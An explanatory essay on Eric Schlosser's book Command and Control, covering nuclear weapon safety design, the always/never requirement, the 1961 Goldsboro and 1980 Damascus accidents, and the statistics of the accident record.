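# Eric Schlosser's Command and Control: nuclear weapon safety and the always/never requirement

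## What is Command and Control about, and what does "always/never" require?

*Command and Control: Nuclear Weapons, the Damascus Accident, and the Illusion of Safety* (2013) is a history of American nuclear weapons by the investigative journalist Eric Schlosser. It focuses on the bombs and warheads that almost went off during the Cold War, in burning bombers, mid-air break-ups and one exploding missile silo. Schlosser acknowledges that no American weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, but argues that the margin of safety was often far thinner than officials admitted. The engineers in the book used "always/never" as shorthand for what the country wanted of these weapons. A weapon must always work when its use is authorised, and must never detonate by accident or without authority.

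Schlosser, until then best known for *Fast Food Nation*, was visiting Air Force bases to research an article on war in space when officers who had once served on missile crews began telling him stories, he told Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Eric Schlosser* (2014). One was about a night in September 1980 near Damascus, Arkansas, when a repairman dropped a socket that pierced a Titan II missile, which later exploded and killed an airman. Schlosser planned a short book about that accident, but it grew into a longer one that alternates between two threads. The first follows the accident almost minute by minute, largely from interviews with people who were there, many of them reluctant at first to talk. The second runs from the wartime Manhattan Project to the end of the Cold War and covers weapon design, war plans and the systems for ordering an attack, drawing on documents that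 Schlosser obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

Schlosser argues, as his subtitle suggests, that safety was an illusion maintained by secrecy. He managed to obtain a document that lists at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, according to *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a long review by a former Strategic Air Command officer who became a critic of launch policy. Schlosser later went further in *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), where he maintains that the Pentagon's official list of accidents contains errors and leaves out key events.

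Secrecy also kept information from people inside the government. Sandia, the national laboratory that designs the weapons' non-nuclear parts, including their safety devices, was separate from the Air Force units that handled the weapons. Eventually the Air Force no longer told Sandia's engineers about every accident, according to the historian of nuclear secrecy Alex Wellerstein (2014, *Accidents and the bomb*). He explains the result with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the "certainty trough". People who build a technology know how it can fail, so they keep some doubts. People who are committed to it but see only the finished figures have the fewest doubts, and outsiders have the most. Wellerstein puts the Sandia engineers in the first group and the Air Force commanders in the second, so on his account the illusion of safety can persist without anyone lying.

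### From the capsule to the sealed pit

Most of the weapons in the book work by implosion. The pit, at the centre, is a piece of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a shape that cannot sustain a chain reaction. High explosive fitted with electrical detonators surrounds it. If the detonators fire at the same instant, the explosive squeezes the pit evenly, starting a runaway chain reaction. In a hydrogen bomb, this first explosion then ignites a second, larger stage.

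Current reaches the detonators in several steps, which Stevens (2001) describes in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, drawing on three decades of work on them. In a typical bomb of the late 1950s, the crew sent a 28-volt signal that turned the arm/safe switch to "arm". After release, an electrical pulse set off the thermal batteries, dry chemical cells that produce no voltage until heated. Some designs also had a switch that closed only if the bomb sensed a proper fall. The batteries charged a capacitor, and the fuze released that charge into the detonators.

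The first generation of bombs could not cause a nuclear explosion by accident because the nuclear core was kept in a separate capsule. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission at first had custody of the capsules, and the crew inserted one only in preparation for a strike. Stevens calls this control absolute rather than probabilistic, except in cases of deliberate human misuse. But the bombs were slow to prepare. The wet-cell batteries of the early 1950s needed charging and lasted less than a month once inside the weapon.

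The sealed-pit weapon removed both delays. Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs, worked out how to build the core permanently into the explosive, which also made better use of scarce fissile material. Thermal batteries could be stored indefinitely. From about 1957, new weapons always contained everything needed for a nuclear explosion. This suited the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the bombers and land-based missiles and wanted part of its force on constant alert. It also meant that a crashing bomber now carried a complete bomb.

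Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) include a 1958 paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and a briefing that told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". But Stevens cites a later Sandia review that found that the requirements for the earliest sealed-pit weapons permitted probabilities between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000. A Sandia survey of February 1959, apparently by the young physicist Carl Carlson, described safety as a matter of "playing percentages". Carlson also pointed out that others might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war.

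### Why the two halves conflict

In *Always/Never*, Sandia National Laboratories' documentary about its own work, the phrase describes a requirement for hardware. The weapon must always work at the president's command, even after decades in storage, and must never go off because of an accident, a broken part, a mistake or sabotage. These requirements can conflict, because a mechanism that makes a bomb less likely to explode in a crash can also make it "more likely to be a dud", in Schlosser's words as quoted by The American Prospect (2013).

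Adding barriers to a bomb's firing circuit makes an accidental firing less likely but a dud more likely. Suppose each barrier has a probability *q* of letting current through in an accident and a probability *p* of blocking it when the crew wants the bomb to work. If current must pass through *n* barriers in a row and they fail independently, the chance of an accidental firing is *qⁿ* and the chance of a dud is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, or roughly *np*. If *p* and *q* are both one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, a second barrier cuts the accident risk to one in a million and raises the dud rate to about two in a thousand.

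To improve reliability, designers instead place two components in parallel so that either can do the job, but this also gives stray current two ways through. Stevens writes that early weapon designers relied heavily on this duplication because fissile material was scarce and every bomb had to work. Los Alamos at first aimed for fewer than one dud in 50,000 uses. A joint committee relaxed the goal to about one in a hundred once material became more plentiful.

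On these figures, each barrier divides the accident risk by a thousand and adds only a little to the dud rate. But the risks can be multiplied this way only if the barriers fail independently, and a single fire could melt both at once. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, warns in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* that each added precaution makes a system more complex and its operators more complacent. He cites a 2007 flight in which a B-52 carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without its crew knowing, because everyone assumed that someone else had checked.

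Military commanders also worried about delay. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff on 27 February 1959 that he wanted "a point of balance" between safety and "weapon reliability and quick reaction time". A pin that somebody must pull can delay a bomber that has only minutes to get away, even if it doesn't turn the bomb into a dud. Carlson accepted in his survey that month that readiness ruled out absolute safety, but he and Power disagreed about where the balance lay. Power thought an accidental detonation "extremely remote" and objected to some of the existing safety controls, while Carlson wanted weapons that could better withstand human error and sabotage.

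In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on civilian control of nuclear weapons, the political scientist Peter Feaver applies "always" and "never" more widely, to the whole chain of command. "Always" means that the arsenal stays usable even after a surprise attack. Otherwise, Feaver told a Senate committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), an enemy has a reason to strike first. "Never" rules out accidental or unauthorised use. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third demand from the 1992 book, exceptionally strict civilian control, and call the result a trilemma.

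Their main example is pre-delegation, by which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if Washington cannot respond. This helps "always", because the weapons can still be used if the capital is destroyed. It hurts "never", because a commander with that power can also make an unauthorised order look genuine. Redesigning a bomb's wiring cannot resolve this conflict. Coded locks, which Sandia developed to keep a weapon inert in the wrong hands, involve both the engineering problem and Feaver's political one. Schlosser writes about both problems, but the accidents at Damascus and at Goldsboro, North Carolina, where a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in 1961, chiefly tested the hardware.

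### One-point safety

A crash or a fire can set off a weapon's high explosive without any signal from the firing circuit. Designers assume that such a detonation begins at a single point. Stevens notes that they judged the chance of two simultaneous starting points small enough to disregard. An explosion that spreads from one side distorts the pit instead of squeezing it evenly, and in most designs it produces little or no nuclear yield. How much this reduces the danger depends on the design. The first implosion bombs needed dozens of explosive segments to go off together, but Wellerstein observes that some weapons need only two points of detonation, so a single accidental one supplies half of what is required.

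The later requirement, in the safety criteria of 1968, put a number on this. If the explosive detonates at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT equivalent must not exceed one in a million (quoted in Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990). Because this limit assumes a detonation, it does not depend on how often bombers crash. It also does not cover plutonium contamination. A one-point-safe weapon can still blow up and kill the people around it. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, their report for the House Armed Services Committee, the three physicists estimated that the explosive in one typical warhead could contaminate about a hundred square kilometres downwind with plutonium.

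They were also wary of the number itself. Three-dimensional computer calculations, which became feasible only in the late 1980s, had shown that the older two-dimensional models were inadequate and sometimes misleading. Some warheads in the stockpile turned out to carry a greater risk of nuclear detonation than their designers had believed.

Under the same criterion, one-point safety must come from the nuclear design itself, not from an added safing device. Stevens describes how such a device failed in an early warhead from Livermore, the second American weapon-design laboratory. A Livermore physicist had hurriedly designed the laboratory's first mechanical safing mechanism, which was driven by a spring-wound motor. It worked well in tests in ordinary air, but the sealed warhead contained no oxygen, and inside it the sliding metal surfaces came to need more force than the spring could supply.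 Inspectors found the fault in weapons already in the stockpile, and the Navy had to accept a costly refit.

Stevens does not name the warhead, but his account fits the W47 of the Polaris submarine missile. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopaedia and a weak source, the W47 failed a one-point test with a yield of 100 tons just before the 1958 test moratorium. The moratorium ruled out the tests needed for a proper redesign, so the designers folded a neutron-absorbing wire of boron and cadmium into the pit, and a small motor was to pull it out during arming. If the wire stayed in, the warhead would be a dud. If the identification is right, a barrier added to meet the "never" requirement kept the warhead from meeting "always", and did so without drawing attention, since a warhead that cannot explode causes no accidents to investigate. Even so, Drell and colleagues wanted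 the ban on such devices re-examined. They thought that keeping the plutonium apart from the explosive until arming might be worth some added weight or lost reliability.

One-point safety is meant to keep a lopsided blast from causing a nuclear explosion, so it offers no protection when the weapon's own circuits fire all the detonators together. Wellerstein asks his readers to imagine a bomb whose firing signal is a plain direct current. In a fire, the solder melts and connects the batteries to the firing switch. The detonators then go off together, as they would over a target, and the symmetrical blast can cause a full nuclear explosion.

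Stevens saw a harmless version of this as an Army officer in 1952 or 1953. During training on a dummy warhead, a technician noticed that battery power had arrived too early and pulled out the arming plug to make the weapon safe, but this fired the detonator circuits. If the warhead had been live, its hundreds of pounds of high explosive would have killed everyone in the building. Sandia later addressed such stray paths with the strong link, which blocks electrical energy until it receives a signal that no accident is likely to imitate.

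### How far to trust the book

Specialists have reviewed Schlosser's book favorably. In his 2014 review *Command and Control*, Wellerstein admitted he had expected little from a journalist, but called the book the best on nuclear weapons in several years. He praised its more than 120 pages of notes and found only minor mistakes, such as confusing the radius and diameter of a component of the Nagasaki bomb.

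Blair thought the book "impressively accurate" and appended 25 clarifications and corrections, mostly about war plans and alerts. Schlosser writes that nobody could stop the American war plan once it was in motion, but Blair describes a coded order for ending the strikes. Schlosser also gives the impression that officers met once or twice a week to assess possible missile attacks, while Blair says that conferences that serious have taken place only a handful of times. Blair asks for evidence in several places, including for the claim that SAC bombers entered Soviet airspace to test its defences. He also disputes that the 2007 flight broke a rule against flying nuclear weapons over the United States, because air was the preferred means of transport under the regulations of the time.

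None of the 25 points addresses the account of how a bomb might detonate in an accident. This lends the account mild support at best, because Blair's expertise was in command systems. For the technical dangers, Schlosser relies on interviews with weapons engineers, who are also the heroes of his story. But documents support the engineers' account too. The Archive has published two of the internal Sandia studies he cites, including Carlson's, and both treat accidental detonation as an unresolved problem.

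The political scientist Robert Farley wrote the least enthusiastic review, in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Book Review*. He found no serious errors and admired the prose, but thought that readers of Sagan and other historians would learn little, and he wanted an explicit theory. He wrote that the list of near-accidents eventually becomes numbing, and that one may even conclude that the military is bad at preventing small accidents but very good at keeping them from becoming large ones. Schlosser draws the opposite lesson from the same record. The number of safeguards still working when the worst accidents ended matters more for deciding between these views than the number of accidents, which cannot settle the question.

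## How close did Goldsboro and Damascus come to a nuclear explosion?

At Goldsboro, one of the two bombs came within a single switch of a full nuclear explosion. Engineers could establish this because the bomb landed almost undamaged, which let them check each step of its arming sequence. There is much less evidence about the Damascus warhead.

The Goldsboro B-52 was on airborne alert, SAC's practice of keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. Sandia sent Bickelman to the crash site, and his *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) describes what he learned. During refuelling over the Atlantic, the tanker crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The leak worsened until the plane lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. Between midnight and 1 a.m. on 24 January 1961, the pilot lost control while preparing to land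 and ordered the crew out. Five of the eight men survived. They reported that both bombs were still aboard when they left, with all the switches at "safe". The plane then broke up at about 9,000 feet.

### The arming sequence

Each bomb was a Mark 39, a sealed-pit hydrogen bomb with a yield of about 3.8 megatons, roughly 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. To use one, the crew had to pull a lanyard that drew safing pins out of the bomb's arming rods, and to set two controls in the aircraft that sent a 28-volt signal to the arm/safe switch inside the bomb.

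The rest was automatic. As the bomb fell away, the arming rods pulled out and triggered a generator, whose single pulse started a low-voltage battery and a 42-second timer. A parachute slowed the fall. After the bomb had fallen a certain distance, a pressure switch closed and let current from the battery reach the arm/safe switch. If that switch was at "arm", the current operated a high-voltage safing switch, which connected the firing capacitors to a second battery. When the timer ran out, this second battery started and charged the capacitors to 2,500 volts. The impact crushed a contact in the bomb's nose, and the capacitors discharged into the detonators.

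The high-voltage safing switch took its operating current through the arm/safe switch, so it added no protection against a fault that moved the arm/safe switch to "arm". The same fault would also operate the high-voltage switch.

Investigators found the two bombs in these conditions:

| Step | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Started | Started |
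| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran its full 42 seconds | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Started | Never started |
| Arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Dial at "arm", contacts never closed |
| Firing capacitors | Uncharged | Uncharged |

On Weapon 1, the break-up of the aircraft pulled out the safing pins, which was normally the crew's first step in arming the bomb. The holes for the pins were undamaged, so Bickelman concluded that the pins had slid out lengthwise, much as they would have if someone had pulled the lanyard. A later Sandia review by R. N. Brodie, quoted at length in Wellerstein's *The final switch* (2013), attributes this to the twisting of the bomb bay. The bomb then came down under its parachute and stood upright in a field with its nose 18 inches into the soil. The contact in the nose delivered its fire signal, but the capacitors had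 no charge to release.

General Power had complained about these lanyards two years earlier, in the letter in which he asked for a "point of balance", because he wanted an arrangement that suited his crews better. After the crash, the Sandia engineers J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland also wanted the lanyards removed, because they could pull the pins without anyone touching them if a plane broke up. In January 1960, the military had approved a modification that made the pins unnecessary, but neither Goldsboro bomb had received it.

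Weapon 2 left the aircraft later and much lower. Bickelman used its timer to estimate a height of about 2,000 to 3,000 feet, though he warned that the bomb's speed and direction at release were guesswork. It hit the ground in free fall and made a crater five feet deep and nine feet across. Its high explosive did not detonate, although the first people on the scene assumed it had. Crews later dug up the parts and found them together inside the hole. Brodie's 1987 review states that the explosive detonated, but Bickelman's account is better evidence because he was there during the digging. The crews recovered the bomb's first stage from about 20 feet down but never found the second, which contained enriched uranium. The government bought an easement that prevents anyone from digging there.

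### The bomb in the headlines

The dial on Weapon 2's arm/safe switch pointed to "arm", which has caused much confusion. In June 2014 the National Security Archive published de Montmollin and Hoagland's report under a headline about a bomb that was "virtually 'armed'" when it crashed. Boing Boing's *new truths revealed about 1961* (2014) repeated the Archive's first account, in which the bomb could have detonated if the shock had not also damaged the switch contacts.

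The bomb found at "arm" could not have produced a nuclear explosion, even with a working switch. The timer still had about half a minute to run, so the high-voltage battery had not started and there was nothing to charge the capacitors. The shock of landing had turned the switch's dial, and when Sandia's engineers took the switch apart, they found that the rotating contacts had come loose from the shaft that turned them. Schlosser wrote to the Archive, which corrected its text within two days to make clear that Weapon 1 was the close call, but left the headline unchanged. Weapon 1 had completed every step except the switch, although a bomb found at "safe" sounds less alarming than one found at "arm".

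According to Bickelman's report, the MC-772, a switch inside the bomb, kept Weapon 1 from detonating. The National Security Archive (2022) instead credits the T-249, but that was the control box in the aircraft. Investigators recovered only burnt pieces of the T-249 controls and inferred from the state of the bombs that the crew had left the controls at "safe".

### How much was one switch worth?

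Bickelman wrote in February 1961 that the safety features of both bombs "behaved in a normal manner". His report became public only in 2021, as did a much fuller text of de Montmollin and Hoagland's report. All three concluded that the arm/safe switch stopped Weapon 1.

In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, went over the accident again while correcting the errors in a popular account of it. He agreed about the facts but was appalled by them. Only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, he wrote, and the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert. Bateman, in *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*, sets out his count: of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, two did not work in the air and a third failed during the fall. (Bateman also gives the bombs' yield as 24 megatons, which is one of the errors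 that Jones was correcting.)

Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary three days before the crash, counted differently. He said in 1983 that the bomb had gone through six of the seven steps to detonation, according to Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself*. The totals depend on what one counts as a step, but in each count only one step remained.

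In 1958 the Joint Chiefs had called the risk negligible, partly because "four separate control mechanisms" had to operate before a sealed-pit weapon could detonate. These may or may not have been Jones's four, but Goldsboro undermined the reasoning either way, because the safeguards did not fail independently. A single event, the break-up of the aircraft, pulled the pins, released the bomb and started everything that followed.

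So much depends on how reliable the last switch was. Engineers in the Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes mention thirty-odd incidents in which such switches had moved unintentionally. Brodie explained that any source of 28 volts could turn the switch, and the wire leading to it might be tens of feet long, so he did not see how anyone could promise that stray current would never reach it in an accident. Jones, too, found it "credible" that a short circuit during a mid-air break-up could have armed the bomb. A few weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, with Mark 39s that did have the new modification. It was meant to keep the low-voltage battery dead while the switch was at "safe", yet the battery in one bomb started. Military analysts thought a short circuit in a cable had probably let the pulse bypass the switch. This was the kind of fault that Jones had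 in mind, though it did not arm the bomb.

This evidence is not enough to calculate a probability, because the engineers do not give the total number of switches. Thirty incidents would be alarming among a few hundred switches, but much less so among many thousands operated daily for years. It is also unclear how many of the incidents happened in crashes.

In the film, Stevens presented both readings of Goldsboro. One can say that the bomb worked exactly as designed, or that all but one switch operated. Bickelman's reading, the first, is right about the switch, which was supposed to stay at "safe" until the crew sent a signal and did so even as the aircraft was destroyed. But it overstates how well the bomb as a whole worked, because the safing pins were also a safety feature and they failed. Jones's reading, the second, is right about the margin, which is what mattered in 1961 for deciding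 whether to keep flying these bombs. That does not mean an explosion was likely that night, since a stray current would have had to reach the right wire at the right moment.

One-point safety would not have helped, because the bomb's own circuit would have fired all the detonators together. Wellerstein estimates that the fallout from a four-megaton explosion on the ground would have reached deadly levels over nearly a thousand square miles.

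### Damascus, 18–19 September 1980

The Titan II burned a fuel and an oxidizer that ignite on contact. The missile in the silo near Damascus held about 85,000 pounds of fuel and 163,000 pounds of oxidizer beneath a nine-megaton warhead. Early in the evening of 18 September, a 21-year-old repairman was removing a pressure cap during on-the-job training when the socket came off his wrench. He had brought a ratchet into the silo instead of the torque wrench that regulations had recently begun to require. The socket fell about 70 feet, bounced and pierced the missile's skin, and fuel sprayed into the silo.

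The leak was dangerous because fuel vapour was building up in a space that was getting hotter, and because the emptying fuel tank could collapse under the weight of the missile above it, including the oxidizer. The local commander wanted to open the silo door to let the vapour out. As Sagan recounts in The American Scholar, senior officers at SAC headquarters overruled him. They feared that an explosion with the door open would throw the warhead out of the silo.

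The crew had by then abandoned the control centre, so nobody could read the instruments or operate the equipment from inside. Hours later, two missile mechanics, Jeff Kennedy and David Livingston, went back into the complex in protective suits. At about three in the morning Livingston switched on an exhaust fan, and a spark, probably from the fan, ignited the vapour. The silo door, which weighed about 740 tons, had been kept shut, but the explosion tore it off and threw the warhead out. The warhead rose a thousand feet according to Blair, or several hundred according to The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, and landed some 200 yards from the silo. Livingston died of his injuries, and 21 other people were hurt. Nobody can know whether venting the silo would have saved the missile.

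The Air Force soon maintained that nobody had ordered Livingston to turn on the fan. Kennedy, who survived, strongly disputed this. He received a reprimand for going into the complex earlier that night against orders. If Kennedy was right, someone further up the chain of command made the fatal decision. Schlosser saw a pattern in the Air Force's response. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Eric Schlosser's 'Command and Control' probes the safety of nukes* (2013), he writes that blaming "the people at the bottom" protected their superiors and hid the fact that fallible people cannot run an infallible system. The secretary of the Air Force told the press that the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate" and that "accidents happen".

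Retrieving a damaged warhead can be dangerous. In December 1964 a technician working on a fuse triggered a small rocket on a Minuteman missile in South Dakota, and the warhead fell 75 feet to the bottom of the silo. Sandia's report on the accident, published by the National Security Archive in 2022, warns that a careless recovery could have had "serious consequences". Rocket engineers worried that static electricity might set something off, so the team electrically isolated the warhead from the crane and lifted it out in a nylon net. The report recommended that the weapons laboratories send people to any such accident, whether or not the Air Force asked for them.

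The Damascus warhead was recovered. Its high explosive had not detonated, and the only alpha radiation anyone found was on top of the weapon. Sagan writes that its final arming mechanisms had not operated. That is reassuring but gives little indication of how many other barriers remained, and there is no public list of components like the one for Goldsboro. Officials told the public that a nuclear explosion had been almost impossible.

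In the mid-1970s, Sandia's own engineers named four weapons whose detonation safety needed attention on a "time urgent" basis. One was the B53, the bomb from which the Titan warhead derived. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but the four weapons remained a concern, according to Brodie. The finding does not apply directly to the warhead, because bombs and missile warheads have different arming systems, but it does show that officials had no good basis for calling the system perfectly safe in 1980. Blair estimates that if the warhead had exploded, it would have caused a few thousand casualties near Damascus and, with the wrong weather, hundreds of thousands of deaths from fallout.

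### What can a record of no detonations show?

Press accounts give the number of American nuclear weapon accidents as 32, "hundreds", about 1,000 or 1,200. The figures differ mostly because they count different things. The Defense Department officially recognises 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. The figure of 1,200 is a count of weapons, and one event can involve several. The figure of about 1,000 comes from the Department of Defense's *Accidents and Incidents*, a list compiled in 1967 and published in 2023. It covers only 1957 to 1967 and includes trivial mishaps. "Hundreds" is journalists' shorthand for lists of this kind. Blair also speaks of 32 serious accidents, but for 1950 to 1968. Almost all the accidents on the official list happened before 1969, so he is probably describing nearly the same set.

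Schlosser told Drollette that the official list is a poor guide to danger. By his count, 16 of the 32 accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, because the bomb was incomplete or had no core. The list omits an accident at Lakenheath in England, days before Goldsboro, in which a fighter dropped its fuel tanks on the runway and the resulting fire engulfed the hydrogen bomb beneath the plane. Firefighters put the fire out before the bomb's high explosive went off. The list also omits a 1960 incident in which a crew unloaded from a Navy plane an atomic bomb whose firing capacitors were fully charged. Even harmless entries on the longer list can be informative. In one, technicians simulating a faulty switch on an inert Mark 17 bomb accidentally fired its detonator circuits.

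None of these events produced a nuclear explosion, and it is tempting to conclude that the weapons were safe. A short calculation shows how little the record supports this. Suppose that Blair's 32 serious accidents were all alike and independent, each with the same probability *p* of a nuclear detonation. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − *p*)³². The largest *p* that the record does not rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

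(1 − *p*)³² = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.09

A risk of about 9% per accident is therefore compatible with a record of no detonations. That is only an upper limit. The true figure could be one in a million, and the record is not enough to distinguish between the two. Even if the risk had been 2% per accident, which no government would knowingly accept, the chance of seeing no detonation in 32 accidents would have been slightly better than even.

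The assumptions behind this calculation are false. The accidents were not alike, and counting only the 16 that Schlosser thinks could have led to a nuclear explosion raises the limit to about 17%. Counting the thousand entries on the longer list lowers it to 0.3%, though many of those were never dangerous. The accidents were also not independent, since many weapons shared the same kind of switch and engineers changed designs after some of the crashes. A single detailed post-mortem like the one on Weapon 1 is more informative than the whole tally because it shows which safeguards failed and which remained.

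According to Brodie, a formal review in the 1970s found that for some accident conditions nobody could predict when any weapon in the stockpile would detonate, or even show by analysis how unsafe it was. Senior officials still decided that, because no accidental detonation had happened, they could order more studies and make gradual improvements as new weapons arrived. To show from experience alone that the risk was below one in a million per accident, they would have needed about three million accidents without a detonation.

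## How did Sandia's engineers design for "never", and why did the changes take so long?

Carlson's 1959 survey described safety as "playing percentages", but for years nobody defined the percentages. A typical requirement of the 1960s limited the probability of an accidental detonation to one in a million, without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. According to Stevens, this ambiguity worried Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Pentagon's channel to the Atomic Energy Commission. If the limit was per weapon, an arsenal of ten thousand carried a risk of about one in a hundred, which no official could defend. Sandia's engineers had been aiming for one in a million per accident.

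In March 1968 Walske issued two limits on the probability of an accidental detonation. It must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, such as storage and routine operations, or one in a million per accident in an abnormal environment. Both limits apply to a weapon that has received no arming signal.

A normal environment is one that the weapon must survive in full working order. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire or a crash, it need not stay reliable, so the "always" half of the requirement no longer applies and designers can let the weapon break.

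The National Security Archive, summarising Brodie's history, gives the standard as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. Walske's letter mentions neither a year nor an arsenal, but the figures roughly agree. If each of ten thousand weapons has a lifetime risk of one in a billion, their combined lifetime risk is one in 100,000, or one in a million a year over a ten-year service life. The risk from accidents depends on how many there are. The 32 on the official list average about one a year, which at Walske's limit of one in a million per accident again gives an annual risk of one in a million. Ten accidents a year would make that risk ten times higher, even if every weapon met the limit.

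Walske wrote that he did not expect the new standards to add to development times or costs. The standards applied to future weapons, and those already in service stayed as they were.

### Designing for a fire

Few people at Sandia worked on safety in the 1960s. Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its Livermore branch, pointed this out in a paper, "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", which compared the number of staff assessing safety with the far larger number assessing reliability. Don Cotter, then a manager at Sandia, withdrew the paper and told Brumleve to give specific cases instead of generalities. In January 1968 a B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland. The high explosive in its four hydrogen bombs detonated and spread plutonium over the sea ice. That July Sandia set up a safety department under Stevens, with about half a dozen engineers working for Stan Spray. Stevens thought they would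 either find a way to improve safety by orders of magnitude or go back to ordinary development work.

Sandia's engineers began by distrusting calculated probabilities. Military contractors were using fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine, to derive probabilities of one in ten billion or less, although nobody had data to support such figures. As a trial, Stevens's department drew the circuit of an imaginary electric stove with switches like those of an early nuclear weapon. They used Sandia's fastest computer to search for the ways the stove could fail, and it found far too many for anyone to examine.

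Between 1969 and 1972 the engineers heated the plastics that insulate wires and circuit boards, and found that they char and begin to conduct electricity. Every combination of board and plastic that they tested could short-circuit within a certain range of temperatures and times, so engineers could not rely on a circuit diagram to predict where current would flow in a fire. A simulated electrical fault charred one board from a nuclear version of the Walleye guided bomb. Only about five of these nuclear bombs existed. Sandia urged the government to stop production and recall them, and engineers added fuses.

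Spray's team looked instead for a design whose behaviour in an accident would be simple enough to predict. They had the basic idea by mid-1969 and briefed the Defense Department in late 1970. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, a Sandia presentation, describes it in terms of three principles:

- **Isolation:** a barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts needed for detonation.
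- **Incompatibility:** the weapon responds only to energy or signals that an accident will not produce.
- **Inoperability:** something essential to detonation stops working before the isolation fails.

The barrier needs an opening so that the crew can fire the weapon, and strong links guard that opening. There are usually two, according to Drell and colleagues' report for the House Armed Services Committee, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). One responds to a code from the operator and the other to the motion of a proper flight. A weak link sits beside them.

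Suppose a bomber carrying such a weapon catches fire on the runway. Insulation chars, and current from the aircraft or the bomb's own batteries strays into the wrong wires. In a Mark 39, 28 volts on one particular wire would have turned the arm/safe switch. In this weapon, the barrier stops the current, because neither a steady voltage nor a random surge matches the pattern that operates a strong link. Heat does get through the barrier, and it destroys the weak link, which may be the capacitor that stores the charge for the detonators, at a temperature the strong links can still withstand. If the fire later ruins the strong links too, current can get in, but the fire has already destroyed the component needed to set off the detonators.

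The weak link must fail before the strong link. Designers put the links in the same part of the weapon so that they heat up together, since a flame that reached only a strong link could destroy it first. A failed capacitor also doesn't help if energy from another source sets off the detonators, a route that Brewer calls the "side door". The high explosive may still go off in the heat, in which case one-point safety has to prevent a nuclear yield.

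### What the layers are worth

Modern weapons, on Brewer's account, have three independent safety subsystems, each of which should fail no more than once in a thousand times. One is for normal conditions and two are for accidents. In normal conditions all three must fail before the weapon can detonate, while in an accident designers count only the last two:

Normal conditions: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a billion

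Accident: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a million

These are Walske's limits. Even one of the factors is hard to demonstrate by testing. If a subsystem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each test, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is 0.999*ⁿ*, which falls to one half at *n* = 693. So 693 tests without a failure give only 50% confidence that the subsystem is good enough, and 95% confidence takes about 3,000. Brewer rounds the first figure to 700 and adds that those tests cover only one subset of conditions. A different kind of fire would need its own series.

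He openly accepts that nobody can prove by ordinary testing that a weapon meets Walske's limits. Sandia therefore says that safety is "asserted", on the basis of physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. A separately funded department, which does not answer to the designers, can challenge the assertion at any time. The "always" requirement is much easier to test. Sixty-nine successes are enough to show, with the same 50% confidence, that a link works at least 99% of the time when the crew wants it to.

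Multiplying the subsystems' failure probabilities is again valid only if they fail independently. Suppose both accident subsystems contain the same plastic, and in one accident in 10,000 it chars in a way that makes both fail. The risk is then at least one in 10,000, a hundred times Walske's limit, even though each subsystem still meets its own target. Adding a third subsystem that contains the same plastic would not reduce the risk. The Goldsboro accident had shown this danger, and Brewer recommends using different materials, different kinds of energy and even different design teams.

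The links also make a weapon less reliable. If a weapon has three and each opens on command 99% of the time, all three open 0.99³ of the time, or about 97%. Los Alamos had accepted about one dud in a hundred, and links of that quality would alone cause about three. The military had reason to ask how reliable the links were, but engineers could measure and reduce their failure rate.

### The campaign to refit the old bombs

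Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk, because their designers had not known how circuits behave in a fire. He proposed fitting strong and weak links to four types of bomb.

The first resistance came from inside Sandia. When the laboratory's senior managers heard the proposal in February 1974, some were indifferent and two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, opposed it. According to Stevens, they objected that a refit would suggest Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. They won the argument. Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, then briefed Ernest Graves, the general in charge of weapons at the Atomic Energy Commission,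 but he did nothing.

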